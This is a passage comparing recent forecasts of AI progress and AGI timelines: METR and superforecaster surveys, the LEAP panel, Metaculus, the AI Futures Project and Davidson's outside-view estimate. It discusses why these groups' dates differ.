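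In a pilot survey about hypothetical developments, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters about a threefold speed-up in AI progress. The experts gave it about a 20% chance and the superforecasters about 18%. METR now puts a threefold speed-up at the top of its plausible range for Anthropic.

Other forecasters have also brought their dates forward. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that Sentinel, a forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Sarma and colleagues report that the expected wait for AGI on Metaculus, by the site's own definitions, had already shrunk from about 50 years to about five by early 2026. They see the shared direction of surveys, markets and computation models as a meaningful signal, but point out that nobody can check how well calibrated these methods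 are because no AGI forecast of this kind has yet come true.

The newest large expert survey is the LEAP round of spring 2026, which predates the mathematics results of that summer and autumn and METR's estimate of the acceleration. Some of its short-range forecasts were out of date almost immediately. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and close to the medians of the experts and superforecasters. The 2023 survey of AI researchers produced a well-known forecast of 2047, 13 years earlier than the one Grace and colleagues had collected a year before. That date covers only one of two similar milestones, and AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining it with the much later answers about automating every occupation.

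Old information only partly explains the panel's late dates. Its median superforecaster expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years before the median expert does, but doesn't expect AGI until 2047. Most of that wait comes after AI has become very good at programming. The AI Futures Project expects the remaining steps to take months or a few years, because automated researchers would do the work. The two groups disagree mainly about how far skill at software and research carries over to everything else.

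The panel's answers still reflect a good deal of outside-view reasoning. Both experts and superforecasters chose electricity most often when comparing AI in 2040 with earlier technologies, and the experts placed a quarter of their probability for AGI this century after 2065. The AI Futures Project's forecast uses little outside-view reasoning and does not draw on past inventions. Its baseline is the historical rate of AI progress, and the rest is extrapolation from recent data and a model of how AI speeds up research.

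A forecast based mainly on history would be closer to Davidson's calendar calculation, which now gives a 2.6% chance of AGI by 2036. None of these groups is near that figure. Even the panel's experts, who expect AGI later than the other recent forecasters do, imply a chance of roughly 20% by 2039.
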